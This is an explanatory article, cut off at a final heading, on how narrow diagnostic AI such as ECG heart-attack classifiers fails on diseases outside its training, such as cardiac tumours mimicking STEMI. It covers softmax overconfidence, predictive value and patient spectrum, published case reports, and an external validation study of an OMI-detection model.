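# When a Narrow Diagnostic AI Meets a Disease It Was Not Built For: How the Errors Arise and How Clinical Validation Can Catch Them

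## The heart tool and the cancer patient: what goes wrong

Diagnostic AI is software that takes information about a patient, such as a scan, a photograph of the skin or a recording of the heartbeat, and returns a likely disease. Developers usually build it with machine learning, in which a program adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match doctors' diagnoses in many past cases. Much of this software is narrow, meaning that it recognises a fixed set of conditions from a fixed kind of input. Within those limits, it can match specialists. But a hospital will eventually see a patient with a condition that the developers never included, and the tool will process her data like anyone else's.

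### A constructed case

In a hypothetical case, a 58-year-old woman comes to an emergency department after two weeks of growing breathlessness and some chest tightness. A nurse records an electrocardiogram (ECG), a trace of the heart's electrical activity. The hospital's heart tool, which was trained on a cardiology department's files, labels every ECG as heart attack, heart failure or no heart disease. It labels hers "heart attack" with 94% confidence. The doctor on duty had been wondering about her cough and weight loss, but he now stops pursuing them and begins treatment for a blocked coronary artery, one of the vessels that supply the heart muscle. Some later results fit the label badly, but it stays in the notes and the next doctors work from it. After six weeks, a CT scan shows a cancer in her chest that has grown into the sac around the heart and had disturbed the ECG from the start.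 By then she has spent six weeks taking drugs for a blocked artery she did not have, while her cancer went untreated.

This teaching case is hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) includes a timeline of AI failures from 1959 onwards, but the timeline contains no similar case. The closest match in the paper is a prediction that AI doctors will misdiagnose some patients "in a way a real doctor would not". Real tumours can imitate heart attacks on an ECG, though, so the case is not far-fetched.

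In a similar documented case, doctors missed a disease that the AI tool was built to find. ABP Live's *What Seemed Like Asthma Was Actually A Serious Heart Condition* describes Louie Quiros, 45, who came to a New York emergency department breathless and coughing blood. He had recently been near wildfire smoke in California, and the doctors took his illness for asthma and sent him home with an inhaler. The hospital was running a clinical trial of EchoNext, a tool that searches ordinary ECGs for signs of heart disease that doctors may overlook. EchoNext flagged his ECG, the doctors called him back, and they found severe heart failure.

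In *AI will beat your doctor*, the physician Prasad argues that a 45-year-old smoker with breathlessness, an abnormal ECG and a raised blood marker of heart damage needs a full cardiac work-up whether or not a hospital owns any AI. In his view, the tool only rescued the patient from poor care. The same objection applies to the invented woman, because a doctor who had followed up her cough and weight loss would have ordered the CT scan in the first week, whatever the heart tool returned.

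Three separate faults contribute to the six-week delay: the patient has a disease the tool was not built to detect, the tool gives no warning of this, and the doctor believes its output.

Researchers call a case like hers an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike the cases the tool was trained on. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, discusses applying a system "out of sample" and warns that accuracy suffers when the training data do not adequately represent the patient. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes of AI systems in general that a difference from the training data does not by itself establish failure. If the heart tool had returned "no heart disease", it would have been right, even though the woman's illness appeared nowhere in its training data, and the doctor would have kept looking.

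The missing signal is a design fault. The heart tool has no option for abstention, the usual term for giving no diagnosis and passing the case to a person. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao et al., 2020) starts from the principle that a safe system "should withhold diagnosis on cases outside its validated expertise".

Psychologists would call the doctor's belief automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. Challen cites an experiment in which wrong computer advice on ECGs swayed clinicians. Each fault needs a different fix. A hospital can restrict which patients' traces go to the tool, a developer can add a way for it to abstain, and doctors can learn to treat its label as one finding among several. Any of these might have led to an earlier CT scan.

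### Why the answer is always on the list

The three labels form a closed label list, so the tool outputs one of them whatever the patient has. It cannot output cancer because cancer is not on the list. The reason it gives the wrong label such a high percentage is less obvious.

From the trace, the tool first computes a raw score for each label. A formula named softmax then turns the scores into percentages that add up to 100. With scores $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$, the share of label $i$ is

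$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + e^{s_3}}$$

where $e$ is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose the woman's trace scores 4 for heart attack, 1 for heart failure and 0 for no heart disease. The three exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1.0, their sum is 58.3, and 54.6 divided by 58.3 gives 93.6%. Now take a second trace that scores badly on everything: −6, −9 and −10.

| Label | First trace: score | Share | Second trace: score | Share |
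|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart attack | 4 | 93.6% | −6 | 93.6% |
| Heart failure | 1 | 4.7% | −9 | 4.7% |
| No heart disease | 0 | 1.7% | −10 | 1.7% |

The percentages are identical because every score in the second trace is 10 lower than in the first. This multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same factor, $e^{-10}$, which cancels, so the percentages depend only on the gaps between the scores. The 94% on the woman's printout therefore means that "heart attack" fits her trace much better than the other two labels do. It doesn't show whether any of the three fits at all, because softmax discards any information the scores might have contained about that.

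Some detection methods use the raw scores to identify unfamiliar traces, but the scores are an unreliable guide. Training usually adjusts the program to shrink the difference between its percentages and the correct label. Because the percentages depend only on the gaps between the raw scores, this procedure does not tie the overall level of the scores to how familiar a trace is.

The label "no heart disease" does not solve the problem either, because the makers filled that category with people from their cardiology files whom a cardiologist had examined and found to have healthy hearts. In practice the label means "resembles the healthy people in those files", and a trace disturbed by a tumour may resemble them less than it resembles the patients in any other category. A developer could instead score each disease separately, so that all the percentages can be low at once. This helps with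 unusual inputs in general, but it does little for mimics, which are conditions that produce the same signs as the target disease but have a different cause and need different treatment. Those signs still produce a high score for the target disease.

A language model can be given a written instruction to hold back, though it may not follow it. For its example cases, *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (2026), a framework for reviewing failures of clinical AI, used the same instruction across several models. It told them to list the alternatives when a finding has more than one plausible explanation, and to advise referral when a case is outside their area of competence. The heart tool cannot take such an instruction, and its only output is three percentages.

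### Near and far from the training data

A closed label list produces absurd errors as well as tragic ones. IO+'s *The story of an algorithm* describes a bowel cancer detector that reported cancer in the wood-fibre panels of a hospital ceiling. Its training images showed only bowels with and without cancer, so it had to label the ceiling as one or the other. The story is an anecdote, and the error was fairly harmless because no patient was involved.

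*OpenOOD* (Yang and colleagues, 2022), a set of tests for methods that detect unfamiliar inputs, divides out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs into two kinds. Near-OOD inputs belong to none of the listed classes but otherwise look like the training data, while far-OOD inputs also differ in their whole style. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) applies the same division to medicine. One of its classifiers labels brain scans as either Alzheimer's disease or normal. Its near-OOD inputs were brain scans with stroke damage or large tumours, and its far-OOD inputs were scans of the heart and the abdomen. The classifier can only label a brain tumour as Alzheimer's disease or normal, and Gutbrod and colleagues note that AI models often show high confidence on inputs of this sort even when the prediction is entirely wrong.

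The cancer patient is a near case because her ECG is a proper ECG from a breathless adult, the kind of input the heart tool receives all day. That makes the mismatch harder to notice than if the nurse had given the tool a photograph of a cat.

A worse possibility is that her trace looks exactly like a heart attack's. If a tumour can produce such a trace, then the same trace comes from a heart attack in the cardiology files but sometimes from cancer in the emergency department. This would break an assumption developers often hope to rely on, that only the mix of traces changes between training and use, while the probability of each disease given a trace stays the same. In symbols, $p_0(y \mid x) = p^*(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the trace, $y$ is the disease behind it, $p_0$ describes the training data and $p^*$ describes the patients met later. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al.,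 2016) calls this assumption very strong and untestable, and raises the concern that it could lead to silent failures. No detector that examines the ECG alone could pick out her trace, because nothing about it would be unfamiliar. The difference would have to come from other evidence, such as the cough, the weight loss or a scan.

### What the usual test scores leave out

The makers will usually miss this fault when they test the tool, even though it is crude, for an arithmetical reason.

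A hypothetical test of the tool includes 10,000 breathless patients from the emergency department. Of these, 1,000 have heart disease and 9,000 do not, and ten of the 9,000 have a tumour like hers. The tool is wrong on all ten but right on 95% of the other 9,990, or about 9,490 patients, so its overall accuracy is 94.9%. If it had been right on all ten, its accuracy would have been 95.0%. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance, since the accuracy of such a tool would vary by about 0.4 percentage points either way from one sample of 10,000 to the next. A smaller test can miss the problem altogether, because if one patient in a thousand has such a tumour, more than a third of tests on 1,000 patients would include none.

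Medical researchers rarely use accuracy alone, and their other measures differ in how they count the woman. These measures need a yes-or-no result, so either of the two heart labels counts as a flag here.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the tool flags. If it flags 950 of the 1,000 heart patients, its sensitivity is 95%. The woman is not counted in this figure because she has none of the listed heart diseases.

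Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the tool clears. Suppose it clears 8,540 of 9,000 such patients, or 94.9%. The cancer patient is one of the 460 false alarms, and nothing in the specificity figure distinguishes her from a man with a chest infection whose false alarm an hour's observation would have settled.

The useful figure for the doctor at the bedside is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the disease. The tool has flagged 950 patients correctly and 460 incorrectly, so its PPV is 950 out of 1,410, or 67%. The 94% on the printout can't replace the PPV, because it comes from comparing three labels on one trace rather than from counting patients.

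PPV also depends heavily on which patients are tested. Suppose the unchanged tool reads 1,000 traces at a lung clinic: 20 from people with heart disease, 100 from people with tumours that disturb the ECG as hers does, and 880 from other people. It flags 19 of the heart patients, all 100 of the tumour patients and 44 of the others.

| Measure | Emergency department | Lung clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 95.0% | 95.0% |
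| Specificity | 94.9% | 85.3% |
| PPV | 67.4% | 11.7% |
| Accuracy | 94.9% | 85.5% |

The software is the same, but the patient spectrum has changed. This is the mix of diseases, severities and mimics among the people on whom a tool is tested or used. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023), a philosophical paper on when a model's output counts as knowledge, gives a parallel example of a Covid classifier used on patients with SARS. Where SARS is common, a patient labelled as having Covid quite often has SARS instead. The paper argues that even the correct Covid labels are unsafe there, because each of those patients could easily have had SARS and would have received the same label. The lung clinic's 19 true heart patients are in the same position. Their labels are correct, but a doctor cannot tell them from the 144 wrong ones.

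The Apple Watch's alerts for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, are a published example of low PPV. Challen reports preliminary results in which follow-up ECG patches confirmed only 34% of the alerts. Many wearers are young and at low risk, and false alarms make up a larger share of alerts when few of the people tested have the disease.

Developers of machine learning models often also report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Here, that means ranking a heart patient above a patient without heart disease. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the heart tool had an AUROC of 0.980 in the emergency department with the ten tumour patients left out, including them would lower it only to 0.979, even if each of them outscored every heart patient,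 which is the worst possible result.

These errors matter more as such tools become more widely used. Geekweek's *AI odkryła coś, czego nie widać na zwykłym EKG*, a Polish news report, describes a real ECG tool that found up to 81% of the people with heart failure and up to 90% of those with valve disease in a study of about 67,000 American patients. Both figures are sensitivities, so they don't measure how many of the flagged patients were ill. The researchers think hospitals could run the tool on every ECG, including those ordered for other reasons. That would catch some heart disease early, but it would also expose the tool to patients with every other illness for which hospitals record ECGs. According to Geekweek, the tool can neither confirm nor exclude disease by itself and is meant to pick out people who should get further tests sooner. When it is used that way, a false flag leads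 to an extra scan. The woman in the invented case lost six weeks because her doctor took the flag for a diagnosis.

### Early warnings

The worry predates modern machine learning. *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984) discusses MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on bacterial infections of the blood and on meningitis. It used rules written by experts to recommend antibiotics based on physicians' answers to a series of questions, and it scored about as well as specialists in its intended use. McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, noted that its rules covered bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection and drugs, but "doctors, hospitals, illness and death are absent". If a physician tells MYCIN that a patient has cholera bacteria in his intestines, he wrote, it will recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the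 bacteria, but the patient would most likely die long before then because the damaged intestines lose fluid while the antibiotic works, as McCarthy explained in *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture.

MYCIN closely resembles the heart tool but differs in two ways. If a physician typed in a bacterium that was missing from its database, MYCIN returned "unrecognized response". This check was easy to build because a typed name is either on a list or not, whereas an ECG contains no name to look up. The users' knowledge also differs. McCarthy doubted that the cholera advice would do much harm, because a physician would know that the diarrhoea needs treatment and would look elsewhere for how to treat it, and he suspected that programmers underestimate their users. But his physician already knows that the disease is cholera, while the doctor in the emergency department does not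 know that the patient has cancer and so lacks the fact that would show the advice to be inadequate.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a classifier that gives a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the data for human inspection. The medical case is hypothetical, but the paper also draws on first-hand experience with speech recognition, where systems trained on clean recordings did badly on noisy ones and were often highly confident in their errors. It argues that a model given unfamiliar data should often perform well and should detect when it is performing badly. The heart tool, with its 94.9%, could meet the first requirement and would still fail the second.

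In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, a short article in *Communications of the ACM*, Bundy (2017) blamed people as much as machines. He argued that many people ascribe too much intelligence to narrow systems. They assume, for example, that a program that beats everyone at the board game Go must be clever in other ways too. He listed several likely results, including a medical system that recommends the wrong treatment for a disease "beyond its diagnostic ability", though he presented this as a possibility and cited no case. Bundy wanted AI systems to contain a model of their own scope and limits, and their designers to have a duty to warn users who step outside them.

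## Tumours in the heart read as heart attacks

Doctors have repeatedly made the same mistake as the heart tool without any software. Their published cases depend on how a heart attack appears on an ECG, which uses twelve leads to record the heart's electrical activity from different angles. The ST segment, between the sharp spike of each beat and the rounded wave after it, normally runs level with the baseline. When a coronary artery closes, the segment often rises in the leads that face the muscle losing its blood supply. Doctors call a heart attack identified by this rise a STEMI, short for ST-elevation myocardial infarction. Infarction means the death of tissue from lack of blood.

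Heart muscle keeps dying until the artery opens, so doctors send such a patient straight to catheterisation. A cardiologist threads a thin tube into the coronary arteries, injects dye to show any blockage on an X-ray film (an angiogram), and can prop the artery open with a small mesh tube called a stent. Meanwhile, the laboratory tests the blood for markers such as troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle.

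### A stent for a man with lung cancer

In a case published in 2017, a 68-year-old man with lung cancer came to an emergency room after a sudden episode of breathlessness that had passed by the time he arrived. His ECG showed marked ST elevation in the leads that face the front of the heart and the wall between the ventricles. He reported no chest pain or pressure, and his blood markers showed no damage to the heart muscle. The doctors had no earlier ECG for comparison. They presumed a STEMI and took him for emergency catheterisation.

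At that point, the lack of pain and the normal blood tests counted against a heart attack, but neither ruled one out. Some heart attacks cause only breathlessness, and troponin can take hours to rise, so going ahead based on the ECG was defensible.

The angiogram then seemed to confirm a heart attack. Two arteries were severely narrowed, and a fatty deposit in the artery that supplies the front of the heart had possibly ruptured, which is the usual trigger of a heart attack. The cardiologists placed overlapping stents in that artery. They also noticed that the right ventricle, the chamber that pumps blood to the lungs, moved stiffly, which suggested a tumour. An ultrasound scan showed a large mass in the heart, and a CT scan showed a tumour in the front of the chest that had grown through the sac around the heart and into the wall of the right ventricle.

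The strongest evidence against a heart attack came after the procedure, when the ST elevation persisted, repeated troponin tests remained negative and the man still had no symptoms. If a blocked artery had raised the ST segment, opening it should have let the segment settle, and a heart attack that changed the ECG so much should have released troponin. His doctors came to believe that the tumour had probably caused the ST elevation. He declined further chemotherapy, chose hospice care and died two weeks later.

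Doctors misread the ECG and made each decision, and the published account describes no automated reading. The man had coronary disease in the arteries they stented, and finding it made the wrong explanation of his ECG look right.

That coincidence can mislead anyone who builds a diagnostic tool from hospital records. If a developer counts every ECG that led to a stent as a confirmed heart attack, this man's ECG would enter the training data as a correct example of one. If a similar ECG appeared in the test data, the tool would be marked correct for calling it a heart attack.

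### An AI reader that asks what the doctor suspects

In a more recent case, a doctor thought of cancer straight away. Smith and Grauer (2026), in *ED patient with esophageal cancer and need for G-tube replacement*, describe an elderly man who came to an emergency department to have a feeding tube replaced. Staff took an X-ray to check the new tube and saw fluid in and around his lungs, so they recorded an ECG. The ST segment was raised in nine of the twelve leads.

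The post includes readings from Queen of Hearts, an AI program made by Powerful Medical. It looks for an OMI (occlusion myocardial infarction), a heart attack caused by an acutely blocked or nearly blocked coronary artery, whatever the ST segment looks like. Version 1 of the program worked from a single ECG alone, according to *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"*. It could return only two labels, "OMI" or "Not OMI", with a high, middle or low confidence rating. By the time of the 2026 case, the program also prompted its user to enter whether there was any suspicion of a heart attack, and the post shows its result for each answer.

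One likely reason for the question is the program's intended use. Powerful Medical's *Indications for Use* describes the European version as a tool for adults with symptoms of acute coronary syndrome, which covers heart attacks and threatened heart attacks. A man who has no chest pain and has come about a feeding tube arguably falls outside that group.

Smith saw the ECG while the patient was still in the department. He thought it could show either an OMI or pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart. He asked whether a tumour had spread into the sac, but nobody knew. He then told his colleagues to do a bedside ultrasound. Before the scan, he said that an OMI this large should leave much of the heart wall moving badly, while pericarditis should show as fluid in the sac. The scan showed a large collection of fluid, and the diagnosis was pericarditis.

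Grauer's commentary explains why pericarditis was the more likely diagnosis even before the ultrasound. Pericarditis is rare in patients with new chest pain and no predisposing condition, but this patient had no chest pain and had a cancer that might have spread to neighbouring tissue. The ECG also suggested pericarditis. A blocked artery usually raises the ST segment in fewer leads than this patient's ECG showed, bends it into a dome and depresses it in the leads on the opposite side of the heart. This patient's raised segments sagged in the middle, and there was almost no matching depression. Grauer still would not rule out a blocked artery on the ECG alone. The post gives no laboratory result for the fluid, so cancer is the probable but unproven cause of the pericarditis.

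The AI program may well cope with many such traces. Powerful Medical's *Specificity of the Occlusion Myocardial Infarction-Trained PMcardio "Queen of Hearts" AI-ECG* (2026) reports that the program correctly ruled out an OMI in 95.0% of 242 patients with inflammation of the sac around the heart or of the heart muscle. But the program's question doesn't replace Smith's, because it asks for the doctor's opinion, while he asked for facts about the patient, such as whether there was a tumour or fluid. If the answer affects the result, a doctor who wrongly suspects a heart attack passes that suspicion to the program and may then take its output as independent support.

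### A computer that printed "Anterior STEMI"

Smith's *80-something year old with acute chest pain. 3 visits. Fascinating Ultrasound progression* describes an automated misreading. A man in his eighties with cancer that had spread called an ambulance for sudden chest pain. The computer read his first ECG as "Anterior STEMI", a heart attack in the front wall. Catheterisation showed no acute blockage, and repeated troponin tests were negative. Two weeks later he returned with chest pain and a normal ST segment. Within nine hours of an ultrasound scan that evening, enough fluid had built up around his heart to interfere with its pumping. The final diagnosis was pericarditis.

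This case is the closest of these to the invented one, because a computer diagnosed a heart attack in a cancer patient who was not having one. It differs in two ways. First, although Smith saw no evidence of a heart attack in the front wall, he found other worrying features in the same ECG and would also have sent the man for catheterisation. Second, tests on the fluid did not show what had caused the pericarditis, so we don't know whether the cancer produced the misleading ECG.

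The post doesn't identify the software. ECG machines have long printed automatic diagnoses, but Emergency Medicine Cases, an education site, notes that these programs cannot compare an ECG with the patient's earlier ones. That comparison can be among the most useful evidence when the cause is a tumour.

### How a tumour raises the ST segment

During the ST segment, healthy heart muscle is in much the same electrical state throughout, so little current flows between regions and the ECG line stays flat. Muscle starved of blood is in a different electrical state from the healthy tissue around it, so current flows between the two, and the ECG records this as ST elevation. *Cardiac metastasis mimicking STEMI* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) argues that a tumour growing into the muscle has the same effect, because it changes the electrical behaviour of the tissue it invades. This would explain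 why the leads with ST elevation tend to match the tumour's position. *Cardiac Metastasis Presenting as ST-Elevation Myocardial Infarction* (Lewis, 2023) describes a woman with lung cancer whose ECG pointed to the side wall of the heart, where an MRI scan later showed tumour.

Other doctors regard the mechanism as unsettled. Dean, Kalra and colleagues (2021), in *Metastatic Cardiac Tumor Presenting as an Anteroseptal ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*, list several possible explanations, including inflammation around the tumour, stretching of the muscle fibres, and salts leaking from dying tumour tissue into nearby muscle. They also mention tumours that squeeze a coronary artery from outside or shed fragments into it. In those last two cases the muscle does lose its blood supply, so "heart attack" may be correct but doesn't identify the tumour as the cause.

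A tumour in the sac usually produces a different ECG pattern from a tumour in the muscle. When the sac is inflamed, the ST segment tends to rise in most leads, as it did in the man with the feeding tube. The sac is also the more common site. Le and colleagues report that 69.4% of cardiac metastases involve the sac and 31.8% involve the muscle, with some patients having both.

Tumours reach the heart more often than their rarity in emergency departments suggests. Le and colleagues cite a post-mortem study of patients who had died in hospital, in which 9.1% had metastases in the heart. The share ranged from 1.0% with prostate cancer to 48.4% with mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs. Jung (2021), in *ST-segment elevation due to myocardial invasion of lung cancer*, gives a range of 2.3% to 18.3% across published studies. The variation probably reflects which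 patients each study included and how closely the pathologists looked. Most of these tumours cause no symptoms, so the figures don't show how many would affect an ECG.

### Telling a tumour from a heart attack

The patient's history is the easiest thing to check, but it can mislead whether or not a cancer is known. *Persistent ST-segment elevation due to cardiac metastasis from lung cancer* (Zhou, Zhan and colleagues, 2023) describes an 82-year-old man who was treated for a suspected STEMI before anyone knew he had cancer. *Cardio‐Invasive Metastatic Squamous Cell Carcinoma of the Lung* (Jena, Tiwary and colleagues, 2025) describes a 63-year-old whose lung screening scan had looked clear a year before. He had a long record of heart disease, including bypass surgery, and had two emergency procedures on his coronary arteries in about a week before an ultrasound scan revealed a mass. Even when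 a cancer is known, a patient with ST elevation may be having a heart attack, because, as Jung notes, most cancers are associated with a higher risk of coronary disease.

| Case | Cancer known on arrival | Troponin or similar markers | Coronary arteries | What first showed the tumour in the heart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man of 68 (2017) | Yes | Normal | Two severely narrowed; stents placed | Stiff movement seen at catheterisation |
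| Jung | Yes | Normal | One narrowed; stent placed | PET/CT scan six months earlier |
| Lewis | Yes | Raised | No obstruction | CT scan after catheterisation |
| Zhou and colleagues | No | Slightly raised | No significant narrowing | Ultrasound the next day |
| Jena and colleagues | No | Raised | Severe, long-standing disease; stents placed | Ultrasound after the second procedure |
| Le and colleagues | Yes | Raised but steady | No angiogram | Ultrasound before catheterisation |
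| Dean and colleagues | Yes | Raised but steady | No angiogram | PET scan days earlier |

A single troponin result is a poor guide because a tumour can also damage heart muscle, so the change between results is more useful. In a heart attack, troponin rises and then falls. The patient described by Le and colleagues had readings of 173, 167 and 159 nanograms per litre over three hours, which were far above the normal limit of 14 but changed little. The patient described by Dean and colleagues, a 28-year-old soldier with bone cancer, also had a raised level that remained steady. He was young, had no symptoms and had a known mass in his heart, so his doctors decided against catheterisation, which would have exposed him to the risks of blood thinners and an invasive procedure for little likely benefit.

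The ECG becomes more informative with time. After a heart attack, the ST segment usually falls back over the following days, and deep dips called Q waves often appear where muscle has died. With a tumour, the elevation tends to persist and Q waves are rare. Dean and colleagues summarise a review of 36 published cases in which only one patient had Q waves or a similar sign of dead muscle. The location of the ST elevation does not help distinguish a tumour from a heart attack, since in 35 of the 36 cases it matched the territory of a particular coronary artery, as it would in a heart attack. The elevation does not always persist with a tumour. In the case from Jena and colleagues, the ECG returned to normal after the first procedure, which must have made a heart attack seem more certain.

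These changes take days to appear, and a patient with a blocked artery can't wait for them. An old ECG lets doctors check for change over time without waiting. The 82-year-old's family produced one from four months earlier with much the same ST elevation, which a heart attack that began that day could not explain. Zhou and colleagues saw this ECG only after the angiogram. But an old ECG can mislead if it was recorded before the tumour reached the heart. Jung's patient had a normal one from the year before, so his ST elevation looked new. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cardiac metastasis mimicking acute myocardial infarction in a patient with urachal carcinoma*, compared their patient's ECG with a normal one from six weeks earlier and took the change as evidence for a heart attack, which the angiogram then excluded.

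In Jung's case, the patient's file already contained a better clue. Six months before the chest pain, a PET/CT scan, which shows where tissue is using unusual amounts of sugar, had revealed the lung tumour growing into the heart muscle. The doctors reviewed the scan after placing the stent.

Ultrasound can catch this error within minutes. Le and colleagues describe a patient with oesophageal cancer who had chest pain and ST elevation, with matching depression in the opposite leads, and was first diagnosed with STEMI. Because his blood pressure was very low and his doctors knew about the cancer, they scanned his heart before sending him to catheterisation. They found two large masses in its walls and cancelled the procedure. The scan still needs careful reading. The soldier's ultrasound showed a poorly moving stretch of heart wall, which alone would have suggested a heart attack, but it also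 showed the mass pressing on it.

Most people with this ECG pattern and chest pain need the artery opened fast, and scanning everyone first would delay that. Le and colleagues report that guidelines advise against routine ultrasound before the procedure and reserve it for patients who are unstable or whose diagnosis is in doubt. Zhou and colleagues likewise report that emergency teams in China commonly go straight to the angiogram. Under such a rule, a stable patient is scanned only if the doctor doubts the diagnosis, and a printout that gives "heart attack" with 94% confidence could remove that doubt.

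### What the cases cannot count

Case reports cannot show how often a tumour is mistaken for a heart attack. Doctors write up the patients who surprise them, and nobody counted all the people with ST elevation among whom these few were found. The reports also omit patients whose tumours went unnoticed. If the cardiologists in the 2017 case had overlooked the stiff ventricle and nobody had scanned the man's heart afterwards, his case would probably have been recorded as a heart attack with a successful stent. The same selection may partly explain the rule that a tumour's ST elevation persists, because persistent elevation is one of the things that make doctors look for a tumour.

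The evidence for these diagnoses varies in strength. Xie and colleagues say their most significant limitation is that they had no tissue sample from the heart, and several of the other reports also rest on scans and circumstantial evidence. The evidence is firmer for the 82-year-old, because Zhou and colleagues found tumour cells in the fluid around his heart. In another man with lung cancer and ST elevation, an autopsy found an 8 by 5 centimetre tumour in the heart muscle. Together the reports show that the error happens and how it arises.

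To measure how often this happens, a hospital would have to scan the heart of every patient with a suspected STEMI over some period, before or after catheterisation, and count those with a tumour. To measure how much a tool contributes to the error, it would also have to run the tool on all their ECGs. Without such a count, the figure of ten tumours among 10,000 patients in the heart tool's hypothetical test is a guess.

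## How a heart-attack ECG model was tested, and which patients the score left out

Sharkey, Herman and colleagues (2026) provide part of such a count in *Performance of Artificial Intelligence–Powered ECG Analysis in Suspected ST-Segment Elevation Myocardial Infarction*. They ran Queen of Hearts, the program from the feeding-tube case, on the ECGs of 2,523 people who had emergency catheterisation for a suspected STEMI at three American centres. The program did well on the usual measures, but those measures leave out one patient in eight, including two with cancer and many others whose illness had been mistaken for a blocked artery.

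### From an ECG to a yes or no

Queen of Hearts is a neural network, a program that passes its input through layers of simple calculations. The original version had about 210,000 adjustable numbers, according to the review *From Electrocardiography to the Catheterization Laboratory*. The version that Sharkey and colleagues tested used only the ECG, not the patient's symptoms, blood tests or history of cancer.

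The training labels came mainly from angiograms. Cardiologists grade the flow through a coronary artery on the TIMI scale, from 0 (no blood gets past the blockage) to 3 (normal flow). An ECG was labeled OMI if the angiogram showed an acute culprit (the narrowing that caused the attack) and a flow of 0, 1 or 2. It was also labeled OMI if flow was normal but troponin had peaked at a very high level, since a blocked artery can reopen before the angiogram. All other ECGs were labeled "not OMI".

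"Not OMI" is therefore the correct answer for a patient with a tumour and open arteries. Whether the model gives that answer depends on how closely the patient's ECG resembles one caused by a blocked artery.

The model produces a score between 0 and 1, and its makers choose the threshold above which the score counts as an OMI. In an early test on 2,222 patients, a threshold of 0.1106 gave a sensitivity of 80.6% and a specificity of 93.7%. A threshold of 0.5995 matched the 97.7% specificity of the standard STEMI criteria. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Occlusive Myocardial Infarction from Electrocardiograms Interpreted as "Normal"* reports a sensitivity of 66% at that threshold, about twice that of the STEMI criteria.

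Sharkey and colleagues used 0.5, the product's official threshold for people with chest pain. In *An artificial intelligence model for electrocardiogram detection of occlusion myocardial infarction*, Cooper, Genova and colleagues (2025) describe this threshold as the best setting for finding as many OMIs as possible while keeping specificity above 98% among the patients in the training data. A score above 0.5 does not mean that an OMI is more likely than not.

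Powerful Medical's *OMI AI ECG Model Instructions for Use* (2025) describe the model's output as advice and set out what the doctor should do after each result. After "not OMI", the doctor should consider other causes, such as pericarditis, a torn aorta or a blood clot in the lungs. After "OMI", the doctor should hurry the patient towards treatment and may need to confirm the result with an angiogram, an ultrasound scan, troponin tests or further ECGs. The instructions list no other causes for a positive result, although a doctor whose cancer patient was wrongly flagged would need such a list most.

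### Three groups of patients

The study by Sharkey and colleagues included consecutive patients seen at the three centres between 2018 and 2022. Usually an emergency doctor or ambulance crew had judged that a STEMI was likely, and every patient then had an angiogram. None of these hospitals or patients had contributed data to the model, so this was an external validation. The researchers grouped the patients by whether their troponin was above the normal limit and whether the angiogram showed a culprit artery.

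| | Culprit artery found | No culprit artery |
|---|---|---|
| Troponin raised | 2,076 patients | 314 patients |
| Troponin normal | No group defined | 133 patients |

The main results compare the 2,076 with the 133. The model flagged 1,948 of the 2,076, a sensitivity of 93.8%, and cleared 106 of the 133, a specificity of 79.7%. The AUROC was 0.952.

The positive predictive value (PPV) was 98.6%. The negative predictive value, the share of cleared patients who are free of the disease, was only 45.3% because so few people in this comparison were free of it. Sharkey and colleagues warn that the high proportion of patients with a culprit artery may have inflated the PPV.

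Sensitivity was highest, at 96.3%, when little or no blood was getting through the artery, and fell to 86.9% when flow was normal. Part of that gap comes from a difference in definitions. The 2,076 patients include everyone with a culprit artery and raised troponin, but when flow was normal, a case was labelled OMI in the training data only if troponin was very high. So the study probably counted as misses some ECGs that would have been labelled "not OMI" in training.

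### The patients without a culprit artery

All 314 patients in the omitted group had raised troponin, but their angiograms showed no artery that could explain it. The largest set, 98 people, had MINOCA, a heart attack without a severely narrowed artery. Another 63 had takotsubo syndrome, a sudden and usually temporary weakening of the heart muscle that often follows severe stress. The model flagged 193 of the 314, or 61.5%.

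| Final diagnosis | Patients | Share flagged as OMI |
|---|---|---|
| MINOCA | 98 | 61% |
| Takotsubo syndrome | 63 | 78% |
| Heart muscle weakened by long-term coronary disease | 30 | 87% |
| Cardiac arrest | 28 | 46% |
| Inflammation of the heart muscle and its sac | 27 | 67% |
| All other diagnoses | 68 | about 40%, by subtraction |

Sharkey and colleagues give two reasons for leaving these patients out of the accuracy figures. The group includes diverse conditions that the model was never trained to tell apart, and earlier research had found no ECG feature that reliably separates them from heart attacks with a culprit artery. Both reasons also explain why the model would make mistakes on these patients. But a doctor who receives a flag can't exclude them, because the angiogram that identifies them comes later.

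The study also reported the model's confidence, but didn't split the figures by verdict. The model had high confidence in 250 of its 314 verdicts on this group. It ruled out OMI in only 121 of these patients, so at least 129 people with no culprit artery must have received a high-confidence "OMI" verdict, like the invented woman with her 94%.

Two of the 314 patients had cancer as their final diagnosis, making them the patients in the study most like the invented woman. Sharkey and colleagues don't report whether the model flagged either patient, or whether either cancer had reached the heart. They give separate results only for the five most common diagnoses, which account for about 166 of the 193 flags. The other 27 or so flags were among the remaining 68 patients, who include the two with cancer as well as people with sepsis and respiratory failure.

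### Counting them as negatives

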